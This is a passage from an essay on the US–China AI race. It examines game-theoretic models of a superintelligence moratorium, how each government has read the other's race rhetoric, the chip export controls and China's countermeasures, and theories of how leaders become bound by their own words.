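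*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how high the risk of catastrophe must be for a country to do better by pausing when its rival pauses. If the country builds superintelligence instead, it either wins or causes a catastrophe for everyone. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, pausing is better once the risk exceeds 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect this calculation, because a rival that has paused cannot win. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper, also concludes that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation if they accumulate.

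Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a government's own interest. They allow one country to be ahead of the other. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W = 1 means the winner takes all. C is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, relative to the value of a safe win. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure drawn from surveys of AI researchers, and that pausing carries none.

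If C is low, both countries race. If it is very high, both pause whatever the other does. Intermediate values of C produce an assurance game that Roussel and colleagues call "Trust". When one country is well ahead, "Subversion" is also possible, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

Under their formulas, two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty are in an assurance game, where trust matters, when C is between about 1.6 and about 8.9. Within that range, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. The probability required falls quickly as the danger grows, from about 79 per cent at C = 2 to about 31 per cent at C = 4. The formulas also reproduce the effect of winner-takes-all talk. Two governments that put C at 1.2 are in an assurance game if they think W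 is 0.7, but both race if they come to believe it is 1.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, which would make a moratorium more plausible. But their evidence is mostly open letters, American opinion polls and government initiatives from 2023 and 2024, from which we can learn little about how Chinese leaders weigh the danger against the prize. Their paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. In their formulas, one country still wins safely even when both observe the "moratorium", so the choice is closer to one between careful and careless development.

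### What the simple game leaves out

The game in the first table has only two players. If a government instead faces four rivals, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all four hold back is about 66 per cent. If a single racer is enough to spoil restraint, that is just below the threshold, even though the government expects each rival to hold back.

The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, but a company could race while its government preferred caution, and a foreign government might mistake the company's behaviour for national policy.

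States also have options between racing and holding back completely. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option, in which a country continues development but puts more effort into safety. A government could also hold back a little and see what its rival does. Jervis notes that states that can withstand being cheated don't have to race out of fear, because they can wait for the other side to move first. Waiting is much more dangerous if AI gives a decisive advantage to whoever is a few months ahead.

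Finally, governments observe each other imperfectly. A country that is holding back may still build data centres for ordinary commercial AI, and its rival may mistake them for the start of a sprint. Under the threat of permanent retaliation that Abraham and colleagues describe, one false alarm could set off a race that neither government wanted.

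## How has each side read the other's words about AI?

Talk of an AI race can push a cautious rival into racing only if people in the rival government interpret it as a threat. The longest record of one side interpreting the other's words begins in July 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. American fears of losing an AI race to China date largely from that year.

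### China's 2017 plan and its American readers

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the plan's three targets in English. By 2020, Chinese AI was to be in step with "globally advanced levels", and by 2025 some of it was to lead the world. By 2030, China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

China's AI plan uses plenty of competitive language, calling AI "a new focus of international competition" and seeking a "first-mover advantage" and the "commanding heights" of the technology. It presents this partly as a response to the major developed countries, which it says were already using AI to strengthen their economies and protect their security. It also acknowledges that China lacked high-end chips, major original results and enough top researchers. Other passages deal with slower economic growth, an ageing population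 and the risks of AI, including lost jobs. These aims fit a contest for markets and military strength, but the plan's strategic goals do not include dominating every rival.

American documents seem to have influenced the drafters of China's AI plan. The Obama administration published three reports on AI in late 2016, and the plan was "remarkably similar" to them, according to Business Standard's *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*. Elsa Kania, who helped translate the plan, said in the same article that the American policies were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy.

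The other influence was AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays the board game Go. It beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol in 2016 and the Chinese world champion, Ke Jie, in May 2017. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017), two professors who advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* that the matches had spurred Chinese politicians to invest in AI. CFR's *China's artificial intelligence strategy poses credible threat* calls the 2016 match China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

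So the plan was a reaction to the United States, but more to published strategies and a demonstration of skill than to race talk. The match against Ke Jie probably came too late to shape it much, because the drafters finished on 8 July. A month before the plan came out, *How China is preparing for an AI-powered Future* (He, 2017) already described Chinese targets and government funding for AI. It also called China a latecomer in "the global AI race", so the phrase was in use in Washington before the plan could have alarmed Americans.

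Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reported that China meant to catch up with the United States by 2020. That was a fair reading of the target, since China would have to catch up in order to lead, but the headline writer added the word "war". Technologists in the United States saw China's plan as "a direct challenge to America's lead", comparable to the Apollo moon programme, according to an article excerpted by CNAS (2018). AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* described alarm in the defence establishment. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, which Transformer quotes, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history".

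Even the Chinese plan's resemblance to the Obama reports could look sinister. *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), an op-ed promoted by CNAS, treated it as a sign of ambition, though it could also have suggested that Chinese officials were doing what American officials had recommended for their own country. The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* notes that some commentators called the plan a Sputnik moment for Washington, so people were now applying the Sputnik comparison to both countries.

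The translators were calmer, though they disagreed with one another. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo et al., 2017), Rogier Creemers wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot" and looked more like "a Santa's list". He thought some phrases were there only to soothe feelings in a bureaucracy that works by consensus. Two of his co-authors saw the influence of a declining science ministry that wanted to stay relevant. Creemers called it an error to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination, but he also expected Beijing to spend heavily on it. Kania, writing in the same paper, was more worried. She thought China might overtake the United States, and pointed to the plan's detailed agenda, its funding and the intended sharing of research with the military.

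In a 2019 report for CNAS, Gregory Allen found a large gap between American commentary on China's AI efforts and the facts as he saw them. But his first finding was that Xi Jinping and other Chinese leaders did regard AI leadership as critical to future military and economic power. Jervis called the British view of the German navy "half correct", and the same could be said of the American view of China's plan. China was competing, but many Americans read a sprawling development programme as a single-minded bid for supremacy.

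### What Chinese officials say in public

Chinese officials comment on American language mostly at press briefings. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that called for slower AI development but warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". The Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he wanted restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China to continue. Two days later a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, about the calls for a slowdown.

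Guo's answer exists in several English versions. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, he says that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* uses "threat narratives", while Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) uses "fear-mongering". "Fear-mongering" is harsher because it implies that the speaker is spreading fear on purpose. Guo doesn't say in any of these versions that China feels threatened. He objects to Americans describing China as a threat, a complaint that a government could make without being frightened.

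In other replies, Chinese officials said more about American motives. After Vice President JD Vance warned other countries in February 2025 against working with "authoritarian regimes" on AI, the Foreign Ministry objected to drawing ideological lines and stretching the idea of national security, as Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu* reports. In April 2026 Guo answered American accusations about the intellectual property of AI laboratories by denouncing "smears" and "technological coercion", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). That September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry".

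These officials consistently describe the United States as trying to hold China back. But they were mostly answering accusations of wrongdoing, and spokespeople routinely rebut foreign criticism, so their statements are weak evidence of what China's leaders believe. The 2017 plan is somewhat better evidence because it told Chinese officials what to do and why. It cited other countries' strategies as a reason to act.

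### State media

State media go further than the ministries. According to the Los Angeles Times, a *Global Times* editorial read Amodei's essay as a veiled call to "contain" China and described it as a "Cold War playbook" for AI. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published the next day, cited the essay, along with remarks by President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson, as signs of a winner-takes-all outlook in Washington.

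These articles are in English, for foreign readers, and they support Beijing's case for lifting American restrictions. If American race talk is the problem, the restrictions look like part of it. An editor at a state outlet therefore has a reason to publish the argument about self-fulfilling prophecies whether or not anyone in the leadership believes it.

Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) closely resembles the Western version of that argument. Its guest author, Edemilson Paraná, writes that race narratives can become "performative", or self-fulfilling, and that the result can resemble a "technological security dilemma". American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and Chinese advances then strengthen the American case for restrictions. He also accepts that American concerns reflect "a real technological rivalry". The article shows that the theory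 appeals to a Chinese state magazine, but it doesn't show that Chinese leaders behave as the theory predicts.

### Scholars and analysts

Chinese scholars often appear in the same outlets, so their views are hard to separate completely from the official line. In an opinion piece for the Global Times, the director of an institute at Fudan University finds "hegemonic anxiety" in the language of Trump's AI Action Plan. As he reads it, Americans think they can be secure only while nobody can challenge their lead. That would be Jervis's deep security dilemma, in which what one country needs to be secure is incompatible with what the other needs. He treats the language as evidence of what Washington wants, but expects China to respond to "tangible constraints" by building up its own technology. Washington may then see a new threat and add more restrictions.

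Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan, gives a milder reading in Chen's article. He says Americans talk this way because they know China is a strong competitor and fear it would catch up if they slowed down. A listener who believes that has less reason to suspect the Americans of aggression, but should still expect them to race.

The clearest Chinese statement that race talk is heard as a threat is *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University. Xiao argues that the narrative "encourages policymakers" in both countries "to interpret even defensive or precautionary measures as offensive". Xiao adds that it makes cooperation politically difficult because anyone who proposes it appears to be giving up an advantage. Xiao is well placed to know, but does not name a policymaker or a decision that race talk changed.

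Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that the Chinese government sees calls for a slowdown as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". That reading was plausible in Amodei's case, since he wanted to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". Some Americans are just as suspicious of appeals from the Chinese side. Transformer reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation at an event with two Chinese scientists, the head of an advocacy group funded by Meta said that Chinese propaganda was aimed at persuading Americans to stop building data centres. If people in both countries see calls for caution as a trick, softer language alone will not reassure them.

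### The Lutnick remarks and Nvidia's H20 chip

It is hard to find a case in which words alone, without a hostile policy, provoked a government. The best candidate involves the H20, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia sells in China. The Trump administration blocked sales in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. On 15 July, with sales about to resume, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reversal on the television channel CNBC. He said the United States would sell China only its "fourth best" chips, but enough of them that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*).

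In August the *Financial Times* reported that senior Chinese officials had found this "insulting" and that three agencies had begun discouraging purchases. Notebookcheck reported that within a week of the interview, the Cyberspace Administration of China told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop placing new orders, on security grounds. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* adds that China's planning agency asked firms not to buy any Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* notes that "addicted" has strong cultural overtones in China, presumably because of the nineteenth-century opium trade.

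If that account is right, Lutnick's remarks led China to respond to a more permissive American policy as though it had become harsher. But the claim about motive comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources. Il Sole 24 Ore's *China against Nvidia's Ai chips after Lutnick's 'offensive' statements* and *China scrutiny of Nvidia chips sparked by 'insulting' remarks from US official* (2025) both repeat the *Financial Times*, as do the three accounts above, so they add no confirmation.

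Other reporters did confirm the pressure on buyers. More than a week before the *Financial Times* story about the insult, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) described official notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government and national security work. A similar Reuters report, based on three sources and carried in Deccan Chronicle as *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*, said officials raised worries about information security and asked companies why they did not buy from Chinese suppliers. Business Day's *China warns local firms on Nvidia's H20 chips after backdoor claims* (2025) mentions Beijing's wish to promote Huawei's chips as well as claims that the H20 had a "backdoor", a hidden means of access.

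Later events favour these explanations, since one offensive interview can't easily account for all that followed. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration told companies to cancel orders for a different Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025). Several had planned to buy tens of thousands. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*, noted that Huawei and another Chinese designer, Cambricon, had started to catch up with Nvidia. In January 2026 Beijing reportedly asked some firms to halt orders for the H200 as well and was expected to make them buy domestic chips, according to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*. Chinese customs reportedly barred another Nvidia product during Trump's state visit in 2026, while Nvidia's chief executive was in the country with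 him, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*.

Lutnick's remarks probably affected the timing or force of a policy that China was pursuing anyway. He told Chinese officials that the sales were meant to keep their country dependent, which could have convinced even those who took no offence that buying the chips was unwise. China's response also fits fear of dependence better than a race to superintelligence, since a government in such a race would probably want every chip it could get.

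### Do governments discount foreign speeches?

Lutnick was talking to an American audience, and so are most American politicians who invoke the race. Johnson argued against hurried AI regulation by saying the country would "lose the race to China", CBS News reports, and Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done. A competent Chinese diplomat knows this too, and should treat much of the talk as weak evidence of American intentions.

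Chinese experts seem to discount American talk of an AI race. Xin traces the rhetoric to American worries about losing a lead, and Beijing Review printed Paraná's observation that OpenAI invokes China when it argues for infrastructure and favourable policy. But they should discount it less when the speaker controls something China needs. Lutnick's department administers the chip export controls, so Beijing could learn more from his account of what the sales were for than from a senator's joke about robots.

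To discount the other country's rhetoric, readers also need to understand its politics. Creemers could recognise phrases in the 2017 plan that Chinese officials had put in to placate one another, but most American readers could not, so they took the language as a challenge. Yet American officials had been writing in much the same way. In his preface to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Paul Scharre notes that US leaders had already made AI a major part of a Pentagon strategy to reinvigorate "American military technological dominance".

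## Did race talk lead to the chip export controls, and how did China respond?

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. The Chinese government couldn't ignore rules that stopped its companies from buying chips they needed. If race talk led to those restrictions, and China responded by competing harder, then the talk helped create a race even if nobody in Beijing took American speeches seriously.

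There is fairly good evidence that some of China's countermeasures were a response to the American controls. There is weaker evidence that race talk led to the controls, or that China's countermeasures led Washington to tighten them.

### From the 2021 Commission report to the 2022 controls

The National Security Commission on AI, an official advisory body chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported in 2021 that the United States was not ready for what was coming. "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans," it wrote, as quoted by Transformer. It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration's export controls of October 2022 covered both the equipment and the chips.

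Some of the same people worked on both. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the controls to several officials who had overlapped at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and at the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had worked at the Commission and earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers. Davis's blog post *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, which is hostile to the policy, calls these experts a "clique" that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

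So a small group with strong views about AI seems to have played a large part in the policy, but that doesn't show that race talk produced it. A few well-placed specialists could have persuaded their colleagues in private, with arguments about weapons, even if no newspaper had ever mentioned an AI race.

According to Transformer, Biden's strategy came partly from the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. But the October 2022 rule came a month before ChatGPT, and the article says key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT. The belief therefore explains the later tightening better than it explains the original rule. Chips had been a source of tension since 2018, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, and Washington had restricted sales to particular Chinese firms before it restricted sales to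 the whole country.

In *Chips, China, and Choke Points*, Steinfeld (2025), a critic who thinks the controls defeat their own purpose, describes the government's aim as slowing China's progress in AI, quantum computing and other technology relevant to advanced weapons. This is a contest for military advantage rather than a race to build AGI. By the end of Biden's term, his officials were talking more openly of a race. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every move by his senior team "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

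The breadth of the rules doesn't prove that officials were concerned with more than weapons. The rules apply to any chip above a performance threshold, whoever the buyer is, while a rule aimed only at weapons could have named military buyers. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, yet provide no way to do so. An official concerned only with missiles might therefore have written an equally broad rule.

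The United States tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024. In early 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration divided the world into three tiers with different access to chips. It also banned exports of closed model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, to American adversaries, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). Transformer appears to be wrong in placing the limits on weights in the 2022 rule. The worldwide scheme is harder to explain by concern about weapons alone, and it came when talk of imminent AGI was common among policymakers.

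### What "When the chips are down" found

In the unpublished paper *When the chips are down* (April 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace how technology companies and their allies used the story of a race with China to press for policies including export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Lu's article in Transformer sets out much of the paper's argument. Lu compares what the companies and their allies said in testimony, advertisements and submissions to government with the contracts they won, the organisations they funded and the officials they knew.

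Two groups used the same story of an AI race to support opposite policies on chips. Schmidt, CSET, the think tank RAND and the AI company Anthropic were influential under Biden, when policy came to focus on keeping chips from China so that China could not reach AGI first. The Trump administration has closer ties to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel. Several of its officials share Nvidia's view that America wins by selling chips widely, which Sriram Krishnan summed up as "Winning the AI race = market share" (quoted in AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, 2025).

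Race talk can't explain the controls by itself, because officials used it just as readily to justify relaxing them. The two camps disagreed about what winning the race meant. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that the case against selling advanced chips depends on superintelligence being close. An official who expects it soon has a strong reason to withhold chips, but otherwise the revenue from China is a reason to sell them. This fits the earlier point that believing in a winner-takes-all prize does more damage than using the word "race".

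Lu has good evidence of who said what and who stood to gain, but it can't show what officials would have done without lobbying. Nvidia had as much money and access as anyone, and it still spent years losing the argument over its sales to China. Lu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funded CSET and RAND. If that biases the article, it should be in favor of the people behind the controls.

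### How China responded

China retaliated most clearly by restricting mineral exports. In 2023 it limited exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. In December 2024 it generally banned shipments of both to the United States, along with antimony and certain superhard materials, and tightened its checks on graphite. Many observers saw this as a response to Biden's latest restrictions on chips and equipment, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The threat was serious because China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium.

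In Chinese accounts, these measures are for security rather than revenge. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, says in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) that the controls protect national security and help prevent instability abroad. The 2024 notice also banned exports to American military users. By then, each government was withholding materials from the other on the grounds that the other's military might use them.

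The rare-earth controls of 2025 are a less convincing part of the sequence, although people often include them. Rare earths are metals that many key industries depend on. China restricted seven of them in April, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and widened the restrictions in October. Tariffs would have been enough to provoke these restrictions without any dispute over AI. Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and China then suspended several of its measures for a year.

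China's rare-earth restrictions don't fit the spiral model very well. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says that China's export controls "helped pressure Washington to back down". Jervis's deterrence model would predict that response.

China also spent more on its own chip industry. In May 2024 it launched the third phase, worth about $47.5 billion, of its main state chip fund. A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation describes the fund as part of a long effort to depend less on foreign suppliers. Chinese AI developers adapted by using the weaker chips they could still buy legally and designing models that need less computing power, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

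The Chinese government then began to steer demand towards domestic suppliers. By the summer of 2025, around the time of Howard Lutnick's remarks about addiction, it was discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20. It also supported Huawei, Cambricon and two newly listed chip designers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* (February 2026). These measures are more directly connected to the controls than the rare-earth restrictions are, because a buyer that has lost access to a supplier once has good reason to find another, whatever it thinks of the supplier's motives.

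### The H20 and H200 reversals

For more than a year, the United States mostly loosened its export controls despite China's drive for self-sufficiency. If the two governments were in a simple spiral, we would expect the United States to have tightened them.

Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with the earlier limits, but the United States blocked its sale to China from April to July 2025, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result (RTTNews, *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders*, 2026). In December, after his meeting with Xi, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers.

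The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026. Officials had presumed they would refuse such licences, but now they would judge each application separately. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the chips carried a 25 per cent tariff when they entered the country on their way to China.

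China's response to the earlier controls was one reason the United States softened its policy. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, Chinese companies had worked harder on their own chips since 2022, and officials in Washington came to think that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow that effort. Months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also contributed.

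Beijing didn't take up most of the offer. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had reportedly cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says that they held back on their government's guidance. Chinese officials reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through American territory. That requirement helped make the sales acceptable in Washington, but it gave Beijing another reason to distrust them. Beijing also wanted to help domestic chipmakers, which would have been reason enough to discourage the purchases.

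In November 2026 about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Several of China's largest internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the latest quarter. It said it was no longer shipping them but did not explain why.

### The position in late 2026

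American policy had changed again the day before, on 16 November, when the Commerce Department announced a rule restricting the rental of advanced chips in other countries. Chinese firms had rented chips this way to get round the limits on sales. Suppliers now need a licence to sell to data centres that offer Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips provide, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because the US government thinks chips sent there may end up in China.

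John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to protect America's lead in the race for superintelligence, but there are better explanations for its timing. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy in Biden's White House, thinks the controversy around Huang drove it. Huang had resigned the week before over an affair with a woman whom American authorities suspect of working with Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. A Chinese scholar quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* blames "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles". Neither mentions China's mineral bans or its chip fund. The idea was older than the scandal, since the House had passed a bill on remote access in January.

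The new rule was a reaction to Chinese companies getting round the existing controls. But closing a loophole is different from answering a rival's defensive step, because a government that wants its rules to work will close loopholes even if it has no new fear of the other side.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. A week later, on 24 November, it extended its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. Beijing was holding back from further retaliation but kept the means to retaliate. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the suspension leaves in place the general licensing system and the ban on exports for military purposes. Rare-earth shipments were also still far below pre-trade-war levels, according to The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*.

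In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero attributes this restraint to China's need to stop "this spiral of additional export controls", and says that new rare-earth restrictions would wreck the truce. If she is right, Chinese leaders can see where retaliation would lead and are trying to avoid it, whereas theories of the security dilemma tend to assume that governments notice the spiral too late.

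The truce is still fragile. It expires on 10 January 2027, and on 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. Huang, a strong opponent of the controls, got his job back on 23 November with Trump's help. Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200, in two or three years, once they are no longer the best available (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

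### How much did the controls add?

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's escalatory response as a "snowball effect", and warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. But China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the October 2022 controls. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and its industrial plan "Made in China 2025" also predates them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, puts Chinese government support for chips at well over $150 billion between 2014 and 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*.

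If the entire 2024 fund was a response to the controls, that response made up about 32 per cent of the state money if the association's total includes the fund, or about 24 per cent of the larger combined sum if it doesn't. Attributing the whole fund to the controls is generous, since it continued a programme that was already ten years old. However, officials may also have raised other chip spending after 2022, so these shares aren't a strict upper limit. Still, it seems likely that most of the state money would have gone to chips without the controls.

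The controls probably made more difference to demand. China had provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and the freeze on sales eventually wiped out the company's share of the Chinese market. Beijing can subsidise a factory, but it can't easily persuade Alibaba to buy an inferior chip when a better one is on sale. When Washington took the better chip off the market, Huawei gained customers that Beijing would have struggled to find for it.

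This extra effort did not necessarily produce more chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that without the controls, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, would probably have received more public investment and the foreign tools it needed, and would have become a far larger producer of advanced AI chips than any company except Taiwan's TSMC. So the controls may have made China more determined to build its own chips, as critics who talk about a spiral emphasize, but less able to produce them, as defenders of the controls emphasize.

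### The case for the controls without a race

Defenders of the controls can cite strong figures. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, David Feith put American output for the year at the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000, which makes the American figure at least 43 times as large (Feith (2026)). He added that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had named access to chips as the main limit on their ambitions.

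Feith calls computing power China's "principal chokepoint in the AI race", but his argument doesn't depend on there being a race. If advanced chips help to design weapons or plan operations, the United States has a reason to keep them from a military rival, whether or not that rival is racing to develop AI. Governments refuse to sell jet engines to rivals for the same reason. In the assurance game, a government that thinks its rival may be expansionist can reasonably choose not to arm it.

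The weakest part of this case is the assumption that the controls keep chips from the Chinese armed forces. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail, partly because of smuggling. In January 2026 American authorities shut down a network that had relabeled Nvidia chips with the name of a fictional company. An army may also need far fewer chips than a company that trains the largest models, so smuggling too small to sustain a national AI industry could still be enough for military use. The controls may therefore slow China's commercial AI more than its military AI, although keeping chips from the army is the better reason for having them.

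An official who worried only about weapons might accept that result as an unavoidable side effect, while one who believed in a race to superintelligence would see it as the policy's purpose. The Foreign Ministry's objection to the November rule, that Washington "unreasonably suppresses the development of China's high-tech industries", applies to either motive.

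## Can leaders be trapped by their own race talk?

American officials cited the race with China both when they restricted chip sales and when they loosened those restrictions. This fits poorly with the common worry that politicians who have promised to win will be unable to slow down later, even if they come to think they should. Political scientists have described several ways public language can constrain the people who use it, and each requires different evidence.

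### Four ways that words can bind

Frank Schimmelfennig (2001) developed the idea of rhetorical entrapment in *The Community Trap* to explain why the European Union agreed to admit the former communist countries to its east. Germany and Britain favoured enlargement, but France and several southern members expected to lose money or influence and could block it. All of them, however, had said for decades that the Community was open to Europe's other democracies, and supporters of enlargement kept reminding them of this. In Schimmelfennig's account, the reluctant governments gave way without changing their minds about their interests, because open opposition would have exposed them as hypocrites.

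In *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms*, Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson (2007) describe a related process, rhetorical coercion. A speaker frames an issue so that the opponent can't find a reply the watching public would accept, even if the opponent has never spoken about the issue before. Their example is the Druze, an Arab minority in Israel whose men serve in the army. Druze leaders argued that citizens who carry the same duties deserve the same rights, and Jewish politicians had no acceptable way to reject that principle in a country that honours military service so highly. Krebs and Jackson don't try to establish whether anyone was persuaded, because their argument requires only that the opponent had no acceptable reply left.

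Audience costs are the penalties a leader faces at home for backing down from a public commitment. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), James Fearon modelled a crisis in which two governments can attack, back down or keep escalating in public. The longer they escalate, the more each would lose by backing down, until a leader may prefer to fight. These potential losses make public threats more credible, because a leader who doesn't intend to carry out a threat has a reason not to make it.

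Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) is about states that expand until they ruin themselves. Groups that profit from expansion, such as navies and arms manufacturers, exaggerate foreign threats to win public support. Snyder calls it "blowback" when the leaders who spread these myths come to believe them, or when the public believes them so firmly that the leaders can't take them back. Such politics helped produce the German fleet that alarmed Britain before 1914. The fleet pleased heavy industry, grain tariffs pleased landowners, and nationalist propaganda helped keep the two groups allied.

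| | What stops the leader from changing course | Does the leader still want to change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rhetorical entrapment** | Critics quote the leader's own earlier words | Yes |
| **Rhetorical coercion** | No reply is left that the public would accept | Yes |
| **Audience costs** | Voters would punish a broken commitment | Yes |
| **Blowback** | The leader, or the public, has come to believe the exaggerated threat | Not if the leader believes it |

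A leader who has believed in the race from the beginning doesn't belong anywhere in this table, because his own talk doesn't trap him. He will refuse to slow down because he believes in the race, which is also why he talked about it.

### How large is the penalty for backing down?

Audience costs are hard to find in the historical record. Kenneth Schultz explained in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001) that leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down will either keep quiet or carry out their threats, so historians rarely see the heaviest penalties.

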